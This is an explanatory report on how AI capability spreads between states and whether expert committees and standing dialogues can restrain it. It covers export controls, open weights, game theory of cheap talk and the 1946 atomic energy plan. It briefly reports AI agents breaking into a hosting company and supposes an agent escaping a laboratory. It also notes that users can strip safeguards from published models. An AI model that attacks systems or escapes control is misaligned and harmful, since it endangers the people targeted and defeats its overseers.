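# Committees and International Dialogue as Tools for Managing the Spread of AI Between States

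## How does AI spread between states, and what are committees and dialogues meant to do about it?

AI proliferation is the spread of dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) capabilities, or the means to build them, to states that did not have them. The term "proliferation" comes from nuclear policy, where it refers to the spread of bombs and the material and knowledge for making them. Governments can respond with treaties or with export controls, which are national laws that require a licence to send listed goods, software or knowledge abroad. They can also set up expert committees to establish the facts and report on them, and hold recurring dialogues to exchange warnings, intentions and commitments. The main doubt about these committees and dialogues is whether they change states' behaviour or only their statements.

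Most AI that crosses a border does so as an ordinary product. A ministry that uses a foreign model to translate documents has adopted a technology without making its neighbours less safe. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox, counted eight open-weight models among the ten most used in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes software developers' requests to hundreds of models. Chinese companies had built seven of the eight, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers the model learned in training, so anyone with enough computing power can download and run it.

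Adoption and proliferation are hard to separate because the same model file can serve both. When OpenAI's AI agents broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face defended itself partly with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gave the same model ten tasks in writing exploits, programs that turn a software flaw into a way into a computer. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused none of them. Whether such a model's arrival in a country counts as proliferation depends on what the model can do, what the state could already do, and whether the state holds the weights or only rents access. Holding the weights matters because the developer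 of a closed model keeps them private and can cut a customer off.

### The channels

Chips are the easiest channel for a government to see. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable at the time, takes a very large number of specialised chips, and few companies can make them, among them TSMC, Intel, SMIC and Samsung (Scher, 2026). Scher, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on how governments could check that others keep to a halt in AI research, notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that chips and data centres are the only inputs to AI research with a notable physical footprint. The states that host chipmakers and their suppliers can refuse licences, though SMIC is Chinese and therefore outside American control.

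A customer in one country can get around chip controls by renting computing in another, because no goods cross a border. Only the cloud company and the government that regulates it can stop such a customer, and they first have to find out who the customer is. Scher regards a cluster of eight H100s, a type of data-centre chip, as effectively undetectable, and cites a 2025 analysis by Barnett which found that researchers had developed around half of the innovations behind two large language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing capacity than that. Chip controls can therefore hold back large training runs, but they do much less to limit the experiments that improve the methods.

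A developer decides whether to publish a model's weights, unless its home government forbids it, and publication cannot be undone. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, explains why this matters. The developer of a closed model can monitor how people use it, ban users, repair its safeguards or withdraw it. After publication, the developer permanently loses these options, and users can remove the model's trained refusals. Many decisions about publication are now made in China, where American licensing officers have no say. The White House has set up a voluntary review of certain closed frontier models for cyber risk, but according to The Next Web, it does not so far cover open ones.

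The hardware needed to run a downloaded model is a real obstacle to an amateur but a small one to a state with a data centre. The files of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's configuration for running it lists 64 or more AI chips. Tom's Hardware reports that on Mozilla's chart, the best open model that fits on one server scores 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on one chip scores 23 points below.

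Theft gives a state the newest model without delay. The company that holds the weights has to keep intruders out, with whatever help its government gives, and Scher judges that corporate security is unlikely to withstand well-resourced state attackers. A theft can also stay secret, so third countries may not know who has the model. Theft does less damage than publication in one respect, because a state that steals a model has its own reasons to guard it, and the capability may reach only one more state instead of all of them.

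Distillation means training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one, which passes on part of its ability. The follower sends the stronger model a great many questions and trains on the answers, so it needs access to the model but not its weights. Customs officers have nothing to inspect, and the company that sells the access is best placed to interfere. It can look for bulk questioning and close accounts, but a question asked in order to copy the model can look like any other, and a determined buyer can spread the work over many accounts.

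Published research spreads AI methods. Researchers and their employers can choose not to publish, and governments can impose secrecy. The US Atomic Energy Act, which Scher mentions as a precedent, makes information about the design of nuclear weapons secret by default. He expects secrecy to work for a while. If leading groups neither published nor leaked their methods, outsiders would have to rely on what the open-source community knows, which is perhaps several months behind the frontier. But an AI method is often a small piece of knowledge that one person can remember and pass on in conversation, so secrecy mainly delays the spread of methods.

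AI also spreads when engineers move abroad, taking with them skills that no licence covers in practice. Employers can offer better terms or enforce contracts, and governments can grant or refuse visas, but a democracy cannot easily forbid its citizens to leave. The pool of such people is small. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate, within a range from thousands (counting only technical staff at frontier companies) to tens of millions (counting every software engineer and every employee of an AI chip company). He also expects AI systems to take over much of AI research in time. The weights of those systems would then contain the researchers' skills, so restricting the movement of people would matter less than preventing the transfer of weights.

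### How fast published weights follow the frontier

Published weights are the only channel whose speed outsiders can measure with some precision, because release dates are public and anyone can test the models. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The estimate is of general ability and is based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models.

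For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The time since that date is the gap for the day, and four months is the average over all the days. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI resampled its test results many times and recalculated the scores each time. It treated an open-weight model as having caught up with an older leader if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. This rule is generous, and the gap grows to six months if the open model's best estimate has to be the higher one.

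Epoch AI gives two further reasons why four months may be too short an estimate. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public ones. Closed companies also do not always release their best models, so the real frontier may be ahead of the publicly visible one. Epoch AI's previous estimate, covering January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

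AISI's July 2026 estimate puts the lag at four to seven months, for hacking ability alone. The lower end comes from 70 short tasks in skills such as reverse engineering and cryptography, graded from novice to expert. On these, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. The upper end comes from cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack unaided. On one of them, a 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. AISI treats the cyber ranges as weaker evidence because it has few of them. It had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap has narrowed on its tests.

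Other measurements fall in or near the same span:

- CAISI matched GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026, with a closed model of December 2025 on overall ability and with one of February 2026 on hacking.
- Mozilla arrived at 4.4 months from data on the length of task, in human working time, that models can complete.
- Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, found about 5.7 months with a similar method applied to hacking, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.
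- Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an Epoch AI analysis of October 2026, placed the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months back.
- Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

The lag is between three and seven months, and much of that range comes from which measure is used. Even a lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability when the frontier is moving fast. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported on a British and American study in which Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and the top US models averaged 76.2%. AISI warns that its figure does not predict whether open-weight models will match the unusually large jumps that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

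The lag before open-weight models catch up with leading systems gives defenders time to prepare, but for diplomats it is closer to a deadline. If a committee takes a year to write a report, open-weight models will probably have overtaken the systems it first studied by the time it publishes. The lag also applies only to states that rely on openly released models, since a state that steals weights does not have to wait for them.

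### The dangers between states

Cyberattack is the danger with the best evidence. In December 2026 AISI announced that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into a hardened simulated company network in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed the same test every time. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The test favoured the attacker because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were on watch, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than the testers intended. If open-weight models stayed four to seven months behind, a comparable model would be free to download in the first half of 2027. Open-weight models are already useful to attackers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that its researchers had GLM-5.3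 turn security fixes for Firefox, which were public but had not yet reached users, into working one-click exploits for six releases at roughly $1,000 each.

Help with biological or chemical weapons is a graver danger, but the evidence for it is thinner. Palayer and Bruun (2025) warn that some models could help malicious actors reach critical knowledge for making prohibited weapons, in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions much more often than the US models it tested, though less often than other Chinese ones. The test scored whether the model complied and in how much detail, but not whether its answers were correct. The result is therefore evidence that GLM-5.2 refuses such questions less often than the US models, but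 it is little evidence of how much the model could help someone make a weapon.

Military accidents become more likely as more armed forces rely on systems they do not fully understand. Palayer and Bruun describe AI in targeting, planning and intelligence analysis, with reported uses in Gaza and Ukraine. If such a system misidentified a target near a tense border, the resulting strike could look deliberate. Cyber incidents can be misread in the same way. OpenAI's agents attacked a company. If they had attacked a foreign ministry, its government might have mistaken a developer's accident for a state attack. Published weights make it harder to tell who is responsible, because knowing which model was used in an intrusion does not reveal the attacker when every country has a copy.

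The spread of AI capability can make the technology more dangerous even in the states that had it first, because racing gives governments an incentive to forgo safety tests. A government that believes a rival is four months behind has a reason to discourage a safety test that takes three months, and the rival has a reason to skip its own. Each may prefer that both test, but neither can see from outside whether the other does.

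### Committees, dialogues and the alternatives

No state controls all the channels through which AI spreads. The United States can refuse to license chip exports, but it cannot stop Z.ai from publishing a model, and China cannot make an American company guard its model weights. This is the basic argument for dialogue between states. The proposals take two main forms.

A study committee is a group of experts or officials who have a mandate to establish facts and report them, but no power to make decisions. A typical subject is how far open-weight models lag behind the leading closed ones. A government that thinks the lag is three months will plan differently from one that thinks it is seven, and a joint committee could at least settle which tests to count. A standing dialogue is a series of regularly scheduled talks between governments. Governments use it to share what they know about their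 own countries and others do not, for example that an AI agent has escaped from a laboratory or that a company is about to publish a powerful model.

Diplomats classify dialogues by who takes part. In Track 1 talks, officials speak for their governments and can commit them, which also makes the officials cautious. Track 2 talks bring together private experts, such as academics, retired officials or company scientists. These experts can try out ideas freely but cannot commit their governments, and their conclusions matter only if someone takes them to a minister. Track 1.5 talks mix officials with private experts, often on the understanding that the officials attend in a personal capacity.

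Some bodies combine features of committees and dialogues. A group of governmental experts has led the international discussions on autonomous weapons since 2017. Like a committee, it has a mandate to formulate elements of a possible agreement, but its members represent states and meet in regular sessions, as in a Track 1 dialogue.

| Tool | What it does | Who has to agree | Does it bind? | Main weakness |
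|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study committee | Establishes facts and reports them | Those who appoint it, and its members on the text | No | Governments can ignore the report |
| Standing dialogue | Brings governments together on a schedule to exchange warnings, intentions and commitments | The governments that take part | Only if it leads to an agreement | Promises may be empty, and either side can stop coming |
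| Export control | Requires a licence to send listed items abroad | One government | Yes, for exporters under its law | Other suppliers can fill the gap |
| Treaty | Lays duties on states | Every state that joins | Yes, for its members | Slow to negotiate; some breaches are hard to detect |

The tools can support one another. A dialogue may prepare a treaty, and several suppliers may use a committee's findings to draw up a common list of what to control.

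### Output, outcome and impact

People judging committees and dialogues can easily confuse output, outcome and impact. Output is what these bodies produce, such as a report or a joint statement. Outcome is what states do differently as a result. Impact is how much the danger then shrinks.

Suppose an international committee advises developers to remove hacking material from training data before they publish a model's weights. The advice is an output. If governments write it into law and developers comply, that is an outcome. Moonshot has tried the measure, and its results hint at the size of the impact. In October 2026 the company announced that it had removed cyber-related data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. The Straits Times' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal hacking test, against 90.5% for a similar version without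 the precautions. It still did better than its predecessor, and nobody outside the company has verified the figures.

By those numbers, a real change in behaviour made the published model less dangerous than it would otherwise have been, even as the capabilities available to anyone who downloads a model kept rising. A measure's impact should be judged against what would have happened without it, which is seldom as easy to observe as it was here. It is even harder to determine who deserves credit. A week before Moonshot's announcement, China had proposed export controls on AI tools for generating malware and finding software flaws. If a committee had recommended the same precaution that autumn, it would have had to show that the company was following its advice rather than preparing for the proposed controls.

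## Why would talk change what a state does?

Game theorists call a message cheap talk if it requires no sacrifice to send and binds nobody. Most of what governments tell each other in a dialogue is cheap talk, and a study committee's report binds nobody either. Such messages can change what a government does only by changing what it believes about the consequences of its own choice or about what other governments will choose. A small game helps show when a change of belief is enough to change a government's choice.

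### Two states and a dangerous model

Suppose companies in two states have each built a dangerous model. Each government must decide whether to withhold its model or allow its release, without knowing what the other will decide. The payoffs below include everything each government cares about, such as security, money and prestige.

| Payoff to one state | The other withholds | The other releases |
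|---|---|---|
| It withholds | 4 | 0 |
| It releases | 5 or 3 | 2 |

A state that withholds alone gets 0, because it faces the danger from its rival's model and also loses the market to that rival. The payoff for releasing alone is the one governments may disagree about.

Suppose a state gets 5 if it releases while the other withholds, and 4 if both withhold. If the other state releases, it gets 2 by releasing too and 0 by withholding. Releasing is better whatever the rival does, so the rival's promise of restraint doesn't change a government's choice. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both states release and get 2 although both would have preferred 4.

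Now suppose releasing alone is worth 3. Withholding is now better if the rival withholds (4 against 3), but releasing is still better if the rival releases (2 against 0). The government therefore has to estimate the probability, p, that its rival will withhold. On average, withholding is worth 4p and releasing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, so withholding is at least as good when p is at least 2/3. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together, though each can catch a rabbit alone. Mutual restraint and mutual release are each stable once both sides expect it.

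Committees and dialogues change different numbers in this game. A government might put the payoff for releasing alone at 5 because it assumes that attackers will use the model against other countries. If a committee tests the model and finds that it breaks into the government's own hospitals and banks just as easily, the estimate may fall to 3. A dialogue doesn't change that estimate but can change p, the chance the government gives its rival of withholding. A government that puts this chance at one in two will release, but it will withhold if talks persuade it that the chance is three in four.

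The two effects combine. If releasing alone yields T, withholding is at least as good when 4p ≥ Tp + 2(1 − p), which simplifies to p ≥ 2/(6 − T) for any T below 6. A committee that lowers T from 3 to 2 lowers the required confidence from 2/3 to 1/2. At T = 4, a government would have to be certain that its rival will withhold. Above 4, no degree of confidence is enough, so a dialogue that brings no new facts or incentives cannot produce restraint.

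Both governments have to accept the committee's finding, and each has to know that the other accepts it. A government that accepts the new estimate of 3 but suspects that its rival still believes the old estimate of 5 will expect the rival to release, and will release too. To hold back, it has to think it at least two-thirds likely that the rival shares the new estimate and will act on it. A joint report can give it that confidence, while a secret national study cannot, however good the science. This is a reason to have an international committee even if every country has competent experts of its own.

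Restraint gets harder as more states are involved. If a single release undoes the benefit of everyone else's restraint, a government facing five others has reason to withhold only if the probability that all five withhold is at least 2/3. If their decisions are independent, each of the five has to be about 92% likely to withhold.

### Aumann's objection

The game theorist Robert Aumann doubted that promises could help even in the stag hunt. He concluded in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that an agreement to cooperate in such a game "conveys no information about what the players will do". Suppose a government has already decided to release. It gets a payoff of 3 if its rival withholds and 2 if its rival releases, so it wants the rival to withhold and has every reason to promise restraint. A government that really means to withhold makes the same promise, so the rival cannot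 tell the two apart.

*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) distinguishes two properties that a credible promise might have. A promise is self-committing if the speaker, once believed, does best by keeping it. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. If releasing alone pays 5, a promise to withhold is neither. If releasing alone pays 3, the promise is self-committing, because a government whose rival believes it gets 4 for keeping its word and 3 for breaking it, but it is still not self-signalling. Farrell and Rabin acknowledge the force of Aumann's argument but suspect that talk would do a good deal to get both hunters to hunt the stag. Farrell had earlier suggested that a speaker who has already chosen has a motive to mislead, while one who will choose after speaking, and expects to be believed, has a motive to be honest.

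The objection also depends on the payoffs, and a committee can change governments' estimates of them. If the payoff from releasing alone is 2, a government that plans to release gets the same result whatever its rival does, so it gains nothing by lying. If the payoff is lower, perhaps because a lone releaser takes all the blame for what follows, the government would prefer that its rival release too, so it would admit its plans. A committee that lowers the estimate to 2 or less therefore makes honest talk more likely and also reduces the trust that restraint requires.

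Warnings about accidents can fail for the same reason as promises. If an AI agent from one country breaks into another country's ministry, the first government will want to say it was an accident. A government that had ordered the attack would say the same. The claim carries little information by itself, so the first government has to add something a guilty one would not want to give, such as the agent's logs or the means to shut it down.

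### What makes a promise believable

One answer to Aumann is to make messages harder to send. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) reviews the theory, which began with the example of workers who acquire education to show employers that they are able. Education works as a signal because able workers find it easier than less able ones do, not merely because it is hard.

The same condition applies to states. A government may not know whether its rival's payoff for releasing alone is 3 or 5, and may withhold only if it is convinced that the payoff is 3. A rival with the lower payoff gains 2 by being believed, because it gets 4 from mutual restraint instead of 2 from mutual release. A rival with the higher payoff is less trustworthy but gains more by being believed, because it can release alone and get 5 instead of 2. An expensive summit that costs both the same therefore cannot show which kind of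 rival the government faces. A useful signal has to be mainly a burden on a state that intends to release. A law against publishing the model might do this, because a government that means to withhold loses little by passing it, while one that means to release would have to repeal it in public.

Repeated meetings can make restraint worthwhile even when releasing alone yields 5 points. Suppose the states face the same choice with every new model, and each withholds until the other releases, then releases every time after that. A state that breaks the agreement gets 5 points instead of 4 in that round, but 2 instead of 4 in every later round. If a government values each round at a fraction d of the one before it, the later losses add up to 2d/(1 − d). Restraint is worthwhile when these losses are at least as large as the 1 point gained, which is true when d is at least 1/3, so a government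 does not have to be very patient.

However, the cheating has to be detected. Everyone can see when a state publishes weights, but not when it secretly transfers them to an ally. If a cheating state can collect 5 for two rounds before its rival notices, d has to be at least 0.58. The calculation also assumes that later rounds will matter. A government that expects the next model to give its owner a lasting lead has little reason to protect a relationship, and states cannot recall published weights and start over.

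Repetition does not remove Aumann's difficulty either. Farrell and Rabin consider two companies that could raise prices by both restricting output. Each wants the other to cut output even if it plans to cheat, so an invitation to collude is not self-signalling unless the punishment for cheating is worse than never having colluded. Antitrust law nevertheless discourages competitors from discussing prices, and Farrell and Rabin find that experiments generally support this caution.

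Reputation extends the repeated game to other partners and subjects. A government that breaks its word on AI may find that others distrust it on trade, which gives it another reason not to lie. But a lie harms a government's reputation only if others discover it, and a leader about to leave office may not mind leaving the consequences to a successor.

Verification goes further because it replaces promises with evidence. Sobel describes what happens when people can prove what they know and cannot make false statements. Suppose states can show how well their companies guard model weights. The state with the best security will show its results. The next best then gains by showing its own, because others would otherwise group it with the states whose security is worse. The same reasoning applies to each state in turn until only the worst has nothing to gain, so no one has to compel disclosure.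 This depends on everyone agreeing about which results are good and on each state being able to prove its position.

AI capabilities do not fully meet the last condition. In Sobel's example, a pianist can prove that she plays at least as well as she just did, but not that she plays no better, because she may have played badly on purpose. A government can likewise demonstrate that a model can find software flaws, but it has a much harder time proving that the model, or a second one it has not mentioned, can do no more.

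### How much truth survives a conflict of interest

Governments that share information usually have interests that only partly overlap. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) modeled what a better-informed speaker can convey to a listener in this situation. The speaker knows a number and reports on it, and the listener decides how to act based on the report. The speaker wants the listener to take a somewhat larger action than the listener would choose if it knew the number too. Crawford and Sobel proved that under these conditions an exact report is not believable, but a vague one can be.

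A simple case of their model shows why. One state has tested a new kind of AI model and knows how dangerous it is on a scale from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely beforehand. A rival will decide how tightly to restrict similar AI models at home, and wants its restrictions to match the danger. The first state wants those restrictions to be 10 points tighter than that, because they would slow a competitor. If the rival believed exact figures, the first state would add 10 to each, and the rival would learn to subtract 10. The first state would then add 20, and soon the rival could learn nothing from the figures.

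Suppose the rival listens only for "low", meaning a danger below 30, or "high", meaning a danger above 30. With no other information, it does best to set restrictions at the middle of the range, which is 15 for "low" and 65 for "high". If the true danger is exactly 30, the first state wants restrictions of 40, which is 25 points from either response, so it has no preference between the two words. Below 30 it prefers "low", and above 30 it prefers "high". It therefore tells the truth, because exaggerating a low danger would raise the rival's restrictions too far above the level it wants.

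The more the two states' interests conflict, the less information the first state can credibly convey. In this example, if it wants only 5 extra points of restriction, three messages can be credible. With 1 extra point there can be seven, and with 25 or more, no message can change what the rival already believed. A competitor's warning about AI danger is therefore informative as long as its wish to slow the listener down is modest. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects incorrect statements in the original proof, and the theorem stands.

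Even when honest talk is possible, it isn't guaranteed. If listeners ignore every message, speakers have no reason to choose their words with care, and listeners are then right to ignore them. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, and Sobel notes that every cheap-talk game has one, even when both sides want the same thing. Farrell and Rabin think it absurd to expect babbling from people who share a language and have no motive to lie. It may be less absurd to expect it in diplomacy, where a dialogue can produce the same prepared statements for years.

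### What happens in the laboratory

Experimenters have tested these arguments by paying people, mostly students, to play such games. They usually compare pairs who can announce their intentions before choosing with pairs who cannot. The table shows the share of pairs that reached the best joint outcome, which corresponds to both states withholding.

| Experiment | Does a player who defects gain if the other cooperates? | Without talk | With talk |
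|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues, stag hunt | No | 0% | 53% if one player spoke, 90% if both did |
| Clark and colleagues, stag hunt | No | 2% | 70% |
| Clark and colleagues, stag hunt | Yes | 5.5% | 18.5% |
| Charness, stag hunt | Yes | 16% | 86% |
| Charness, prisoner's dilemma | Yes | Not tested | 2% |

Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross ran the earliest of these experiments, in *Communication in coordination games* (1992). The figures above come from the last 11 of 22 rounds. In their game, the safe choice paid the same whatever the other player did, so Aumann's objection did not apply. Announcements by both players almost always led to the best outcome. In other games, which included a cooperative strategy, announcements by both players did not always reduce failures to coordinate.

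Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, tested the objection directly. They had 160 people at the University of Manchester play ten rounds, each against a different opponent. Half played a game like that of Cooper and colleagues. The other half played it with slightly different payoffs, so that a player who chose the safe option now gained if the other took the risk. Players announced much the same intentions in both games but kept their agreements far less often in the second. When both had announced the risky choice, both made it 93% of the time in the first game (137 of 148 cases) and 25% of the time in the second (32 of 130).

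In the second game, talk also raised the share of pairs in which only one player took the risk, from 27% without announcements to 47% with them. A player who takes the risk alone gets nothing, like a state that withholds alone. A weak promise can therefore be worse than no promise if it persuades only one side.

Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, found almost the opposite with 252 people in Barcelona. One player in each pair marked an intended move on a slip of paper, and then both players chose. In one of his three stag hunts, which required the same two-thirds confidence as the game between the two states, 84% of pairs reached the best outcome with a message and 21% without. He then tried the payoffs under which talk had failed in Manchester, and 84% of pairs again reached the best outcome, so the payoffs cannot explain why the two laboratories got different results. In Barcelona,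 only one player in each pair sent a message, the message was on paper instead of a screen, and the students were different. Charness does not claim to know which of these differences mattered.

He also tested Farrell's point about timing. When players had to choose their move before writing the message, and their partners knew it, the rate of the best outcome fell to 38%. Results varied widely between groups, and on the most cautious statistical test they did not differ significantly from those of players who could not communicate. If governments behave like these players, a dialogue held after a release decision will achieve much less than one held before it.

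Charness's prisoner's dilemma results matched the theory's prediction. Speakers promised to cooperate in 71 of 90 pairings but kept the promise in seven. Across the wider literature, however, people in such dilemmas cooperate much more when they can talk. *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, 2010) combined 45 results and found an average effect of d = 1.01, where d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread within the groups. If scores follow a bell curve, this means the average person who could communicate cooperated more than about 84% of those who could not.

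Balliet found that face-to-face discussion raised cooperation much more than written messages did (d = 1.21 versus 0.46), which may explain why a tick on a slip of paper had so little effect in Barcelona. A later meta-analysis, *Institutions and cooperation*, covered six decades of research and found that communication and sanctions raised cooperation more than the other features it examined. Cooperation was also higher where interests conflicted less.

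Farrell and Rabin suggest that people cooperate even when they could earn more by cheating because many of them like to cooperate with someone who cooperates with them. In terms of the two-state game, good faith lowers each state's private value of cheating from 5 to 3, and discussion then helps the states coordinate.

A state may have no such feelings. A diplomat who has spent a week with a counterpart may be reluctant to deceive her, but the decision is usually made by a minister who has never met her and who may owe his position to people who want the model released. Officials can also regard deceiving a rival as a duty. Laboratory players know the payoffs exactly and see the result within minutes, whereas governments argue about the payoffs and may never learn what a rival did. The laboratory stakes were also small, as Charness's players earned about $10.

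Other differences favour states. Experimenters often match strangers anonymously to keep reputation out of the results, while governments know whom they are dealing with and will meet again. Governments can also inspect, pass laws and attach penalties, which Charness's students could not do. The experiments are good evidence that cheap talk can change behaviour when mutual restraint is stable, and that its effect varies greatly with the payoffs and the setting, but they do not show how large the effect would be between governments.

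### Institutions, experts and persuasion

Among international relations scholars' accounts of why states might respond to talk, Robert Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984) is the closest to the repeated game. Keohane assumed that states are self-interested and that no government stands above them, and argued that they would still want institutions because institutions make information easier to get. Common rules settle in advance what counts as a breach. Regular meetings make breaches easier to notice, and a state that cheats on one subject risks its agreements on other subjects. On this account, a standing dialogue influences states mainly through routine, by raising p and lengthening the time over which they expect to deal with one another, without altering what any state wants.

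In a 1992 article on how states come to know what they want, Peter Haas described epistemic communities, which are networks of recognised experts who share beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence and a preferred policy. When a problem is new and technical, leaders are unsure where their interests lie and turn to these experts. The experts gain most influence when they get government positions, where they can keep advising after a conference ends. Haas's mechanism corresponds to the change from 5 to 3.

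Emanuel Adler applied the idea to nuclear arms control in the same year. He traced arms control to a community of American strategists and scientists who argued in the late 1950s and early 1960s that both superpowers would be safer if neither could hope to win by striking first. Their ideas reached the Kennedy administration and spread to Soviet scientists and officials, partly through private meetings. Adler saw the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences as a result. In his account, the experts began as a national group, and the other country later adopted their ideas for its own reasons.

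Both accounts depend on experts broadly agreeing. If specialists are divided about how dangerous a model is, a government can choose those who support what it already intended to do. A committee appointed by rival governments may be divided in the same way, and its members can then agree only on a text that doesn't change any government's estimate of the danger.

Thomas Risse, drawing on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, argued in "Let's Argue!" (2000) that diplomats sometimes try to find out what is true or right and are prepared to change their minds, whereas bargainers exchange threats and offers while their aims stay fixed. He thought such openness most likely when the participants share some understanding of the world and treat one another as equals. Persuasion could then change the payoffs themselves, for example if a government came to regard the harm to foreigners as its own concern.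 Risse also described how insincere talk can trap a government. If it accepts a principle to quiet its critics, it has to defend its conduct in those terms afterwards and may end up making real concessions.

### The realist answer

Realists hold that states with no government above them care most about power and survival, and that talk follows from these interests instead of shaping them. In "The False Promise of International Institutions" (1994), John Mearsheimer argued that institutions reflect the distribution of power and have little independent effect on what states do. In his view, strong states create institutions and ignore them when it suits them. Stephen Krasner argued in 1991 that states often agree on the value of cooperating but disagree about the terms. Better information does not settle such disagreements, and in his study of global communications the stronger states tended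 to get the terms they preferred.

Joseph Grieco's version can be put into the two-state game. He argued in 1988 that states worry about how much their rivals gain, and defined a state's satisfaction as its own payoff minus k times the amount by which its rival's payoff exceeds its own. The number k measures how much the state minds falling behind and, equally, how much it enjoys being ahead. Suppose releasing alone pays 3 and leaves the rival with 0. Releasing alone is then worth 3 + 3k, and withholding alone is worth −3k. Mutual restraint is still worth 4, because neither state is ahead.

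The confidence needed for restraint rises from 2/3 to 2/3 + k. A state with k = 0.1 has to be about 77% sure that its rival will also hold back. Once k passes 1/3, releasing is better whatever the rival does, and the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma again. A pair of friendly states and a pair of rivals could therefore accept every figure in the same committee report and still act differently. The realist objection is strongest between states that see AI as the basis of future military power, because their k is likely to be high.

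The realist objection is less convincing as a claim about all talk. Even a state that cares only about power needs to know whether an AI model can damage its own defences, and wants to avoid a war over a misread accident. Realists can reply that states hold serious talks only when their interests already favour agreement, so the talks get credit for restraint that would have happened anyway. Studies of treaty design have the same problem because governments choose which terms to sign. The objection also applies to Adler's case, because the Soviet Union had military and economic reasons to limit missile defences whatever its scientists had learned from Americans.

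The rival accounts differ on when states should change what they do. If Haas is right, governments should sometimes change their positions soon after experts resolve a technical question, even if the balance of power hasn't changed. People have claimed this happened with the 1958 talks on detecting nuclear tests. If Keohane is right, cooperation should weaken when regular meetings stop. Realists would expect cooperation to change only when power or interests do.

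## What did committees and standing talks achieve with earlier dangerous technologies?

Governments have set up committees and standing talks on dangerous technologies since the first atomic bombs. Five cases cover a wide range of these efforts: a plan for international ownership of atomic energy, a conference on detecting nuclear tests, the groups that list sensitive nuclear exports, talks between rival navies, and the United Nations (UN) expert groups on cyber security. None was a controlled experiment, so other causes may explain each result.

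### The plan for atomic energy, 1946

In January 1946 the US secretary of state, James Byrnes, asked a committee of five Americans to study what controls would protect the United States if the UN took up atomic energy. His deputy, Dean Acheson, chaired the committee, which included General Leslie Groves, the head of the wartime bomb project. It appointed five consultants, also all American, to do the detailed work: the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, three company executives, and David Lilienthal, who ran a public power authority.

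The consultants spent more than seven weeks on the problem, with unlimited access to the bomb laboratories and factories. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) recall that they started far apart and expected only to list alternatives, but agreed on the essentials of a plan. They did not trust a system in which states promised not to build bombs and inspectors looked for cheating. Instead, they proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the uranium mines and run every activity that could lead to a bomb. According to an article from Los Alamos National Laboratory, an agency that only enforced rules would not have known enough to recognise new threats.

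The plan also dealt with the risk of collapse. The authority would spread its plants across several countries, so that no state would be left with all of them if the arrangement broke down. The United States would hand over its knowledge in stages and could keep making bombs at first. Acheson's committee estimated that the earliest disclosures might shorten a capable country's five-year bomb programme by as much as a year. The report was good technical work for its time, but it made one important error in assuming that the authority could "denature" nuclear fuel to make it useless for weapons. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) notes that this is not technically possible.

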